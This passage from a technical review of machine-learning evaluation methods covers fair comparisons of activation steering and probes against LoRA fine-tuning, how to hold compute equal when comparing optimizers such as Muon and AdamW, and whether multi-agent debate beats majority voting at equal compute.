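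Model size can also distort a comparison of data efficiency. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, which puts examples in the prompt. They used the same models and the same 16 examples for both, and found that the two methods generalised about equally well to unfamiliar data. On one set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts, fine-tuning was 12 points ahead with 6.7 billion weights and 2 points behind with 30 billion. Several earlier studies had concluded that in-context learning generalises better, but most had tested it in a much larger model than the one they fine-tuned, for example one with 175 billion weights against one with 350 million.

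In some of their experiments, Mosbach and colleagues chose when to stop fine-tuning by testing on the full set of unfamiliar data, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They found that 50 labelled examples from that set would have been enough to choose well. That is far fewer than the full set, but still about three times the 16 labelled examples used for training.

### The labels behind one steering result

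Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, proposed a steering method, CLAS, whose coefficient varies with the context. At each layer, it replaces the activation *h* with

*h* + (*c* · *h* + *b*)*d*

The direction *d* comes from a probe, and training sets *c* and *b*. With ordinary steering, the part in brackets is one fixed number. They compared both with LoRA and ReFT on 11 tasks, such as solving programming problems in C++ when the prompt doesn't name a language. They describe the comparison as one with little labelled data, since each method got ten prompts for steering or fine-tuning. The full count for most tasks is longer:

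| Supervision | Fixed coefficient | CLAS | LoRA and ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled prompts for training the probe | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Labelled prompts for choosing the probe's settings | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Example answers for training | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Example answers for choosing when to stop | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Scored outputs for choosing the coefficient | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The 200 scored outputs come from a sweep of 20 coefficients. The model answered all ten prompts at each coefficient, and GPT-5 mini or an answer key scored the results. Each prompt therefore required 20 scored outputs, though it would count as only one example.

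When Hsu and colleagues learned the fixed coefficient from the ten example answers instead of using those scores, average accuracy was 16 to 28 points lower, depending on the model. Someone with a judge that can score 200 outputs could also use it to improve fine-tuning, for example by training on the highest-scoring outputs.

The probe labels mattered too. Hsu and colleagues also ran CLAS with a random direction, which requires no probe. ReFT provides another useful comparison, because the version they used also adds a vector with a strength that depends on the activation, but learns the vector from the ten example answers. These are the average accuracies over the 11 tasks, in per cent, for Qwen2.5 and three Llama 3 models of different sizes:

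| Method | Qwen (7B) | Llama (70B) | Llama (8B) | Llama (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAS, direction from a probe | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| CLAS, random direction | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |
| ReFT | 69.8 | 77.2 | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| LoRA | 71.7 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 56.8 |
| Fixed coefficient, direction from a probe | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |

Without the 300 extra probe labels, CLAS scores about the same as LoRA on Qwen and 5 to 12 points lower on the Llama models. Most of its lead over fine-tuning therefore seems to come from those labels rather than from better use of the ten answers.

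The CLAS labels took almost no work to make. For most tasks, Hsu and colleagues made them by adding one of two instructions to the same prompts, such as to answer in C++ or in Python. But anyone who can write that instruction could also generate training data for LoRA, by running the model with the instruction and then fine-tuning the model to give the same answers without it. They could also leave the instruction in the prompt, which requires no labels. On Qwen, this averaged 86.8% on the ten tasks other than jailbreaking, against 86.3% for CLAS.

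The jailbreaking task also strongly affects the averages in the table, because LoRA and ReFT failed at it almost completely. On the other ten tasks, CLAS led LoRA by 7.5, 10.5 and 0.6 points on the three larger models and trailed it by 4.1 on the smallest. Steering with a fixed coefficient did worse than LoRA on all four models. Hsu and colleagues also tried LoRA and ReFT at two higher ranks. Against the best fine-tuning result for each model, CLAS's three leads shrink to 2.1, 3.5 and 0.2 points. This comparison slightly favors fine-tuning, because it selects the best fine-tuning result by test score.

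### Where the curves cross

A method is more data-efficient if it needs fewer labels to reach a given score. A comparison at one dataset size shows which method scores higher at that size, but not whether the other would need five more labels to catch up or 5,000.

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with LoRA and full fine-tuning for judging which of two texts is better. Probes did better on all three Gemma 2 models, but every method was trained on 5,000 examples, and fine-tuning made only one pass over them. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake probes with enough labels, but they don't say how many it would need.

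Hsu and colleagues did vary the number of example answers. These are again average accuracies over all 11 tasks:

| Example answers | Method | Qwen (7B) | Llama (70B) | Llama (8B) | Llama (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | CLAS | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| 10 | LoRA | 71.7 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 56.8 |
| 100 | CLAS | 88.6 | 90.8 | 82.7 | 68.5 |
| 100 | LoRA | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| 450 | CLAS | 89.5 | 90.1 | 86.4 | 69.6 |
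| 450 | LoRA | 86.6 | 87.4 | 82.1 | 68.7 |

On every model, LoRA with 100 answers beat CLAS with ten. CLAS therefore saved at most 90 example answers, and it used 300 labelled prompts to do so. That could be very worthwhile, because labels are much easier to make than answers, but it is a narrower claim than saying CLAS needs less data. On the two smaller Llama models, LoRA overtakes CLAS somewhere between 10 and 100 answers. It falls behind again by 450, but only because its own results got worse.

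McKenzie and colleagues plotted similar curves for detecting high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. Their probes needed about as much data as a fine-tuned model with 1 billion weights and less data than one with 8 billion. But the fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model did better than the probes with the full training set, so its curve must cross theirs at some smaller size. The best type of probe also depended on the size of the training set. A simple average over tokens worked best on small sets, while attention-based probes needed more data.

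The probes in that study read the activations of a model with 70 billion weights, so the comparison varies model size as well as method, as the early studies of in-context learning did. It therefore doesn't show that probing a model takes fewer labels than fine-tuning the same model, but it is still useful to a developer who already runs the larger model and so already computes its activations.

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards truthful answers with its own method, SKOP, which beat LoRA at every number of examples tested. LoRA also did more damage to the model's other abilities as the number of examples grew. But the paper tested only one standard LoRA configuration, and it presents the result as a case study, not an exhaustive comparison. SKOP also used 4,000 texts from ordinary tasks to help protect the model's other abilities, while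 LoRA was trained without any, although mixing them into its training might have reduced the damage.

Prompting the model for an answer needs no training examples, so it is a natural baseline for probes when labels are scarce. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes could outperform prompting with enough data. With little data, the best kind of probe used the model's activations after a prompt had asked about the property being probed. SAE probes showed no such advantage with small datasets in tests by Kantamneni and colleagues.

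The number of labels a probe needs also depends on the task. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cut the training set from 590 examples to 80. The AUC fell by a few hundredths for probes that detect harmful or high-stakes text, but by up to 0.21 for probes that detect instructions. Steering can also need more than a handful of examples. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), accuracy improved up to about 300 to 500 pairs of contrasting examples, and adding more made little difference.

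### Tuning again at every size

LoRA got worse on all four models, by 1.1 to 6.8 points, when it was trained on 450 answers instead of 100. This drop is suspicious because, if the extra answers are as good as the first hundred, they should not hurt a well-tuned method much. At worst, they could be left out of training.

The likely reason is that Hsu and colleagues kept the training settings the same at every size. The number of times training updates the weights is

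updates = passes over the data × examples / batch size

LoRA trained for up to eight passes with a batch size of ten, so it got at most 8 updates with ten answers, 80 with 100 and 360 with 450. The learning rate was 0.003 in every case. One rate is unlikely to suit both 8 updates and 360, so LoRA may have been poorly tuned with both the fewest and the most answers. Stopping at the lowest validation loss protects against training too long, but not against a bad learning rate. If LoRA had scored the same with 450 answers as with 100, it would still lead CLAS on the two smaller Llama models and trail by less than two points on the others.

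*Activation Flow* (2026) used a different rule for its LoRA baseline. It always showed the model 1,024 training examples in batches of four, repeating the labelled items as needed. This fixes the number of updates at 256, but each item in a set of eight would appear 128 times, which makes memorisation more likely. Neither rule suits every training-set size, so the hyperparameter search should include the number of updates.

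Learning rates matter at least as much. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found that full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 points at classifying unsafe prompts when learning rates were fixed in advance. A later search on the validation set showed that the fixed rates had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, enough to account for the whole difference.

The choice of LoRA variant can matter even more when labels are scarce. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) introduced PivotLoRA, which uses the model's activations on the training examples to set the starting values of LoRA's small matrices. With 64 examples from a news classification task, PivotLoRA reached about 89% of the accuracy possible with all the data, while plain LoRA reached about 68%. A probe with accuracy between the two could be reported as better or worse than LoRA,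 depending on which variant the researchers chose as the baseline.

Retuning at every size requires validation labels, and with ten examples there are hardly any to spare. Researchers can give each method the same total number of labels and choose the split between training and validation separately for each method, in line with the rule from Perez and colleagues. Or they can tune settings for ten examples on some tasks and apply them unchanged to others, as long as every method is tuned on the same tasks. Either way, they should repeat the comparison with several random draws of examples, because the result can depend heavily on which ten are drawn.

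## What should be held equal in training: data, steps, operations or time?

Researchers should hold equal whichever resource a method's users will run short of. They should also report the others, because a method can beat its baseline when one resource is held equal and lose to it when another is.

### Five measures of one training run

The amount of data is the number of examples or tokens a model reads during training, counting repeats. A step is one update of the weights. Operations, often called FLOPs, are the additions and multiplications the computer carries out. Wall-clock time is how long training takes from start to finish, and the cost usually rises with it because cloud providers charge by the hour.

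For language models, a rule of thumb links operations to data:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters here are the model's weights. To process a token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to change the weights takes about four more operations per weight, which brings the total to six. The rule leaves out the optimizer's arithmetic and some of the work of comparing tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text. LoRA needs closer to four operations per weight per token, because it doesn't calculate changes to the original weights. Reading activations for a probe needs only two.

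Suppose a team trains a model with 1 billion weights for 100,000 steps of 100,000 tokens each. A new optimizer reaches the same loss in 20% fewer steps. Each of its steps needs only 5% more operations but takes 30% longer (2.6 seconds instead of 2). The team rents its hardware for $3 an hour.

| Measure | Baseline | New optimizer | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 billion | 8 billion | New optimizer |
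| Steps | 100,000 | 80,000 | New optimizer |
| Operations | 6.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 5.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | New optimizer |
| Time | 55.6 hours | 57.8 hours | Baseline |
| Money | $167 | $173 | Baseline |

The new optimizer needs 20% fewer steps, but each step takes 30% longer, so training takes 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times as long. The training times would be equal if each step took 25% longer, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. A paper that plotted loss against steps would show a clear advantage for the new optimizer, even though training with it takes more time.

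Real gaps between operations and time can be much larger. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) compared seven optimizers on several models, including one that generates pictures of faces. On that model, SOAP added 0.3% to the operations in each step but 190% to the time, and Muon added 0.6% to the operations and 104% to the time. Both optimizers do many small matrix calculations there, which leave most of a graphics processor idle. On the text and molecule models, the same kinds of optimizer added 8% to 52% to the time per step.

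Matching operations can also hide a difference in training time when the models differ. *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026) replaces a model's large weight matrices with products of smaller ones. With operations matched, its largest low-rank model took 19% longer to train than the ordinary model. The ordinary model benefits from highly optimized code, so better code for low-rank models might close the gap.

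Matching tokens can be unfair too. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tests whether a language model benefits from a phase of training on synthetic data before it is trained on ordinary text. The synthetic data use a much smaller vocabulary, so the model's output layer is smaller and each token takes fewer operations to process. The study therefore measures the operations per step and gives both sides the same total, which allows extra steps in the synthetic phase. For its largest model, it matches tokens instead, because the output layer accounts for a smaller share of the operations in larger models.

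Time is closest to what most users care about, but it depends on the hardware, the software and what else is running on the machine. Researchers also have to decide which parts of a run to time. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) leaves start-up, compilation, evaluation and the first ten updates out of its training time, but includes those ten in its update count. Memory can matter too. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) gives the example of an optimizer that makes no more progress per token than Adam, but wins because it uses less memory, which allows batches four times as large.

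### Earlier speedups that vanished

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that common measures of efficiency can rank the same models in opposite orders. They also warned that matching operations can severely weaken a baseline. One paper they discuss shrank its baseline language model to 20 million weights to match the computation of a proposed model with 425 million.

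They also warn against claiming that a method does almost as well as a baseline with a fraction of the compute if nobody tuned the baseline to use less compute. A baseline tuned for the best final score often learns slowly at first, and other settings might make it learn faster but end at a slightly lower score.

*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) describes a common form of this mistake. Training normally lowers the learning rate gradually, and a model tends to reach its best performance only once the rate has fallen all the way. Suppose a new method and a baseline both train for 100,000 steps and reach the same loss, the new method in 20 hours and the baseline in 25. The baseline might also have reached that loss in 20 hours if its schedule had been set to finish then. Its learning rate was still too high at 20 hours because the schedule was set for 25, so the five-hour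 difference may not be a real saving.

Kaddour and colleagues gave each method a fixed training budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours and finished lowering the learning rate by the end of it. To compare runs on different machines, they measured time as the number of steps multiplied by the time a step takes on one reference machine. They tested methods that skip or copy layers, methods that select the most useful training examples, and the optimizers Lion and Sophia. With the 24-hour budget, none of these methods clearly beat ordinary training on language tasks.

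Some methods did beat the baseline on small training budgets but lost their advantage on larger ones. Layer stacking trains a shallow network and then copies its layers to make a deeper one. After 6 hours of training, it scored 38.9 on a set of instruction-following tasks, against 34.2 for the baseline. After 24 hours it still scored 38.9, while the baseline had reached 39.5.

### Muon with equal data and with equal time

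Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and on an image classifier trained on two versions of a dataset. They tried 23 configurations of each optimizer on each task, then ran the chosen configuration with five random seeds. The table shows how much lower Muon's validation loss was, averaged over the whole run. Negative numbers mean AdamW did better.

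| Task | Muon's lead with equal data (%) | Muon's lead with equal time (%) | Muon's speed relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model | 3.3 | −7.0 | 0.38 |
| Larger language model | 4.5 | −3.4 | 0.47 |
| Images, balanced classes | 17.0 | 19.7 | 0.34 |
| Images, unbalanced classes | 22.4 | 22.3 | 0.41 |

With equal data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs of runs. But running the optimizer took 56% to 70% of the training time with Muon, compared with 6% to 9% with AdamW. As a result, AdamW had the lower test loss on the language models when training time was held equal.

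The equal-time comparison has the flaw that Kaddour and colleagues described. Akhtar and colleagues planned every run by its number of steps, then compared the optimizers at the time the faster one finished. By then AdamW had completed its schedule, but Muon had done less than half of its steps and its learning rate was still high. Muon could have done better with a schedule planned for the time available. On the larger language model, its final loss was only 0.7% higher than AdamW's, a difference that could be due to chance, so a better schedule might well have put Muon ahead.

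The image results are also hard to interpret, because the time limit seems to have helped Muon by stopping it early. With balanced classes, Muon's lead over AdamW was larger with equal time than with equal data, even though Muon was the slower optimizer. That can happen only if Muon's validation loss rose later in training. AdamW might have gained from stopping early too.

Akhtar and colleagues also estimated the effect of less tuning. With one configuration picked at random from the 23, Muon's average loss was 13.7% above its best and AdamW's was 7.5% above its best. With five configurations, these figures fell to 1.7% and 0.4%. The difference between the optimizers with one configuration is larger than Muon's lead on the language models, so someone who can try only one might do better with AdamW on those models, even with equal data.

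All these models were tiny, with at most 34 million weights, and were trained with a basic version of Muon. A comparison by time also depends partly on how well the method is coded. AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly optimizers reach a target score on nine tasks with fixed hardware, included two versions of Muon in its latest round. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report that the better version scored 0.42 and the other 0.28, where 1 means fastest on every task. Splitting Muon's matrix calculations among the processors accounted for about 0.02 to 0.04 of the difference, and better hyperparameters for 0.11.

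An optimizer's ranking can also depend on the target score. Muon ranked sixth at AlgoPerf's normal targets and first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made them 12% easier. An optimizer that reaches one score quickly may reach a slightly higher one late or never, so a claimed speedup holds only for the score at which it was measured.

### Methods that win only above a certain budget

Some methods do extra work besides training, and a small budget may not cover both. In *Selection Is Not Learning*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied language models that train on problems they generate themselves. Their method, EvoHeir, trains two candidate models in each round, teaches the better one from stored solutions, and keeps the result only if it beats the current model on new questions.

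The EvoHeir paper estimates that an ordinary self-training loop uses 100 units of compute and EvoHeir uses 123.7. Its main results compare methods after ten rounds each, so they don't account for that difference. A separate experiment retrained Qwen3-4B with four methods, giving each the same compute budget. EvoHeir had the highest average score in mathematics when the budget was at least its usual one, but the lowest when the budget was 80% of that.

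The paper's breakdown of the budget explains the reversal. EvoHeir needs 72.7 units for everything except training the model, and the ordinary loop needs 49. At the full budget, that leaves 51 units of training for EvoHeir and 75 for the ordinary loop. At 80% of the budget, which is 99 units, it leaves 26 and 50. EvoHeir can make up for having a third less training than the ordinary loop, but not for having only about half as much. The units come from the researchers' own accounting, not from measured operations or hours, so the exact budget at which the ranking reverses is uncertain.

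### Nominal and realised budgets

A nominal budget is the limit a researcher sets, and the realised budget is what a method uses. *Winning by Peeking* compared three systems that build models automatically, with a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset. The paper's own system, Orcetra, used a median of 120 seconds, while FLAML used 70 and AutoGluon used 62.

The set-up made this worse because the test ran four datasets at once on a 20-core machine, and every system tried to use all the cores. As a result, FLAML and AutoGluon tried fewer models, while Orcetra tried just as many and took longer. Orcetra also reported its best score on the test set, while the other two chose their models without using the test data.

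The corrected test chose Orcetra's models on a validation set, enforced the deadline from outside the program and gave each system the same number of cores. These are the shares of 143 datasets that each system won:

| System | Original test (%) | Corrected test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Orcetra | 59.4 | 34.3 |
| AutoGluon | 19.6 | 27.3 |
| FLAML | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| Tie | 9.8 | 10.5 |

Orcetra's remaining lead over each rival could easily be due to chance. To measure how much of the drop came from selecting on the test set, the paper scored the same searches with and without such selection on 104 datasets. Selecting on the test set accounted for 4.8 percentage points, and the paper attributes most of the other 20 to unequal compute.

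That explanation may be incomplete. In an earlier test that ran one dataset at a time with a 30-second limit, Orcetra and FLAML used almost the same median time, yet Orcetra won on 78.4% of datasets. Unequal time can't explain most of that lead, and an effect of about five points seems too small to explain it.

The corrected budget wasn't exact either. Orcetra still used a median of 72 seconds, partly because it retrained its chosen model after the search ended. A paper should therefore report the time each method took, even if the experiment had a time limit.

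### Who should pay for one-off costs?

Some methods need something that takes a lot of compute to make but can be reused, such as a trained SAE, a synthetic dataset or a good set of hyperparameters. If making it takes *F* units of compute and each use saves *s* units, the total saving equals *F* after *F*/*s* uses. Counting all of *F* in one experiment overstates the method's compute when hundreds of people will share the product, but *F* shouldn't be left out when nobody will use the product again.

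The choice of what to hold equal can decide the result of a comparison. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, its teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares the computation needed to produce a small model of a given quality by distillation and by ordinary training. Distillation often needs less computation if the teacher already exists. If the teacher must be trained for the purpose, ordinary training needs less for every size of small model in the study.

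Time spent once on preparing a training method is recovered only if the method saves time in later runs. Kaddour and colleagues tested a method that uses a small helper model to select training examples. They spent 6 hours training the helper but left this out of the method's compute budget, because many later runs could reuse the helper. The method did no better than ordinary training on language tasks, so reusing the helper there would not recover the 6 hours.

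The compute needed for an SAE depends on whether one already exists for the model and layer. Suppose a team has to train one for a model with 9 billion weights, using 1 billion tokens. Just running the model to collect the activations takes up to 2 × 9 billion × 1 billion, or 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, operations. Fine-tuning the same model with LoRA on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens takes about 4 × 9 billion × 500,000, or 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The team would have to spread the SAE's compute over about a thousand such tasks to match LoRA's compute per task. If another group has already published a suitable SAE, the team avoids almost all of this compute, but a paper should say that the method depends on an existing SAE.

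If a method uses synthetic data, the baseline may be able to use it too. In the comparison with CLAS, for example, LoRA could have trained on generated answers. It would be fairer to let both methods train on the data, or to let the baseline use the same amount of computation in another way.

As with unlearning, whether a comparison should count the hyperparameter search depends on how well the settings carry over to new tasks. AlgoPerf has a track in which each optimizer must use one configuration for all nine tasks. An entry may adjust its settings during a run, but the time spent trying them counts towards its score. Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 configurations each of Muon and NAdamW, a relative of AdamW, and averaged their speeds over the nine tasks. A speed of 1 means reaching the target exactly at the time limit. They estimated some times by extrapolating unfinished runs.

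| | Muon | NAdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Best configuration for each task | 1.97 | 1.51 |
| One configuration for all nine tasks | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Muon is clearly faster for a team that can search separately for each task and reuse the settings many times, but NAdamW is slightly faster if the team has to choose one configuration and keep it. The top row excludes the time spent on the 100 trials, which a team training only one model would have to add.

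## Do methods that spend extra tokens or samples beat the plain model given the same compute?

In most published comparisons, they don't. Sampling the plain model several times and taking the most common answer matches or beats most debate and self-critique methods that use as much compute. Some carefully designed teams of models do better, and debate may help a weak judge supervise a stronger model in ways that voting can't.

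### Baselines that use the same compute

Many methods improve a model's answers by using more compute on each question. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer, read each other's answers and revise their own. In self-critique, a model looks for mistakes in its answer and tries again. A panel of judges combines several ratings of the same text. In long safety reasoning, a model considers at length whether a request is harmful before it responds. Papers often compare these methods with a single short answer, which may use only a fifth or a tenth of the compute.

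Researchers can spend the same compute on the plain model in three ways:

- **Majority vote:** the model answers *n* times and the most common answer wins. When the model reasons step by step before each answer, researchers call this self-consistency.
- **Best-of-*n*:** the model answers *n* times and a scorer, such as a set of software tests or a reward model, picks one answer.
- **A longer reasoning trace:** the model answers once, but reasons for as many tokens as the proposed method uses in total.

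Take a model that gets 60% of questions right, with independent errors. A vote over five answers is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.683

A five-call debate that scores 66% would beat a single answer by six points but lose to the vote, which scores 68.3%. The debate has to beat the vote before any gain can be credited to debating. If wrong answers differ from each other, two matching correct answers may be enough to win the vote, which makes the score to beat even higher.

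A scorer can raise accuracy much further. If the scorer always identified a correct answer when there was one, best-of-five would fail only when all five answers were wrong, so its accuracy would be 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99.0%. A method that uses a scorer should therefore be compared with a baseline that uses the same scorer, and the comparison should count the scorer's compute.

### When the answers share mistakes

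Five answers from one model are rarely independent. The model gets some questions right nearly every time and repeats the same mistake on others. Here are three invented models that all average 60%, assuming that a vote needs more than half the answers to be right:

| Chance that one answer is right | Single answer | Vote over 5 | Vote over a very large number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60.0% | 68.3% | 100% |
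| 80% on half the questions, 40% on the rest | 60.0% | 63.0% | 50% |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest | 60.0% | 57.7% | 50% |

Voting harms the last model's results. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) explains the pattern with the same kind of calculation. As the number of answers grows, the vote's chance of being right approaches 100% on questions where each answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and 0% on the others. Researchers can't work out the vote's score from the model's average accuracy, so they have to run the vote on their own questions.

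Shared mistakes also limit panels of judge models. If five copies of a model all favour long answers, adding five more won't remove that bias.

### Calls, tokens, operations, time or money

The score to beat also depends on the unit of compute. Imagine a debate in which three copies of a model answer a 500-token question and then revise their answers twice, each time after reading everything written so far. Every answer is 300 tokens long. A vote over nine answers uses the same number of calls:

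| | Vote | Debate | Debate relative to vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Tokens written | 2,700 | 2,700 | 1.0 |
| Tokens read and written | 7,200 | 15,300 | 2.1 |
| Price, at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written | 1.8 cents | 2.6 cents | 1.45 |
| Waiting time, with answers produced in parallel where possible | 1 answer | 3 answers | 3.0 |

The number of operations is roughly proportional to the third row, because a model needs about as many operations to read a token as to write one. To match operations, the debate should be compared with a majority vote over 19 answers instead of nine. For a model with 60% accuracy and independent errors, this raises the vote's accuracy from 73.3% to 81.4%.

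As in training, the number of operations is a poor guide to running time. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) also counts the time a processor spends loading the model's weights from memory. The processor loads them once to read a whole question, but again for every token it writes. The paper's formulas imply that writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one, on the hardware it assumes and with 16 questions processed together. The debate in the table would then use only about 1.2 times as much processor time as the vote.

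Agents in long conversations can read far more tokens than they write. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote. Yang and Shi therefore limited only the tokens written, because a limit on all tokens would mostly have penalised a team of agents for rereading the same instructions.

Tasks that use fewer tokens can still take longer. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that single-agent tasks used an average of 121,000 tokens and multi-agent tasks about 63,000. But the multi-agent tasks took 203 seconds on average, longer than any of the four kinds of single-agent task. The two groups of tasks involved different work, so these figures don't show which design is more efficient.

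*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) recommends measuring price or compute depending on the purpose of the comparison. Buyers choosing a system should compare prices. Researchers testing whether an idea works should hold compute equal, because prices fall over time and differ between providers.

### Debate and self-critique against a vote

Wang and colleagues gave each method about 20 calls per question. Self-consistency sampled 20 answers, a debate ran six agents for three rounds, and a self-critique method called Reflexion made ten attempts with nine critiques between them. On GPT-3.5 and other models of the time, Reflexion came last, while self-consistency beat both other methods on four of five datasets and did about as well on the fifth.

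The debate did exactly as well as self-consistency for its first six calls, because its first round is six separate answers. It gained much less from later rounds. Wang and colleagues found that the answers became less varied each time the agents read one another's work, so a popular mistake could spread. One search method, Tree-of-Thoughts, grows several lines of reasoning and drops the weak ones. With GPT-4, it easily beat self-consistency on an arithmetic puzzle where the other methods had stopped improving, but it lost with GPT-3.5.

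Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. They allowed each debate about six calls. These are average scores for GPT-4o-mini on the seven benchmarks where voting is possible:

| Method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Single answer without step-by-step reasoning | 74.0 |
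| Single answer with step-by-step reasoning | 79.0 |
| Self-consistency | 80.4 |
| ChatEval, the best of the debate methods | 78.2 |
| Society of Minds, the original debate method | 77.7 |
| Multi-Persona, the worst of the debate methods | 71.3 |

A paper that used only the first row as its baseline would report a gain of about four points for ChatEval or Society of Minds, but asking the model to think step by step gains five points with one call. Across all four models and nine benchmarks, each debate method did significantly better than a single step-by-step answer in at most 20% of cases.

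Zhang and colleagues also tried debates between two different models, which should share fewer mistakes. Society of Minds averaged 76.7% over all nine benchmarks when it combined GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 74.3% using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% using only Llama. They report this as a win over single answers because they compare it with the two models' average of 72.5%. But GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% with one step-by-step answer, so the mixed debate did no better than the stronger model alone.

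Debate may have done badly in these tests partly because nobody had tuned it well. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) studied Multi-Persona, a debate method in which one agent answers, a second is told to disagree, and a third decides. It was the worst method they tested on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They then told the agents how often to agree. With the rate set to 90%, Multi-Persona became the best method, ahead of self-consistency.

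That result needs some caution because Smit and colleagues chose the 90% agreement setting using 376 questions from MedQA itself, reported the score on the full set, and did not give the voting methods a similar new setting to tune. The setting worked with GPT-4 but less well with Mixtral, and lower agreement was better on trick arithmetic questions. When they instead chose each method's configuration on other medical datasets, self-consistency and another method that combines separate answers performed best.

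Later debate research hasn't explored such settings much. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most used the same basic design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others. A more carefully designed debate might beat the vote more often.

Wunderlich and colleagues provide the best evidence that it can. They varied the number of agents and rounds, and compared methods by estimated processor time. They also tested mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of a model answer, further copies combine those answers over one or more layers, and a final copy writes the result. These are the best scores for Llama-3.1-70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using up to about 20 times the compute of a single step-by-step answer:

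| Method | Best score (%) |
|---|---|
| Single step-by-step answer | 64.3 |
| Self-consistency, 10 answers | 68.7 |
| Debate, 4 agents and 2 rounds | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents, 5 models and 4 layers | 71.4 |

Self-critique scored below the single answer despite using more compute, which agrees with the results for Reflexion. Self-consistency probably wouldn't have closed the gap with mixture-of-agents by sampling more answers, since it had stopped improving at about ten.

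The leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points are still small, given that each score has a margin of error of about three points. Debate and mixture-of-agents each had two numbers to vary while self-consistency had one, so choosing the best configuration on the test questions probably helped them more than it helped self-consistency. Measuring compute by processor time also favours methods with long inputs. But Wunderlich and colleagues saw similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model, so the advantage of mixture-of-agents may well be real.

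### Retrying when a program can check the answer

Best-of-*n* is a particularly strong baseline for programming, because tests can score the samples. Kapoor and colleagues examined three complex coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents run their code on example tests, then debug it, reflect on the failure or search for another solution.

Kapoor and colleagues gave the plain model the same example tests as the agents. In their "warming" baseline, the model tries a problem up to five times, answering a little more randomly each time, and stops when its code passes. Warming's accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost more than 50 times as much.

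Another baseline started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones only after a failure. It was more accurate than one of the agents and cost less than half as much. These results are from 2024, and HumanEval is easy by current standards, so debugging and reflection may help more on long software tasks. Kapoor and colleagues' argument for controlling cost still applies, because retrying alone can raise accuracy. A gain in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a more complex design is better.

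### One agent against a team

Many newer systems divide work between agents instead of having them debate. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. One kind, the sequential team, splits a question into steps and gives each step to a different agent. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over two datasets and four models.

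| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 37.6 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 37.9 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 38.9 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 |

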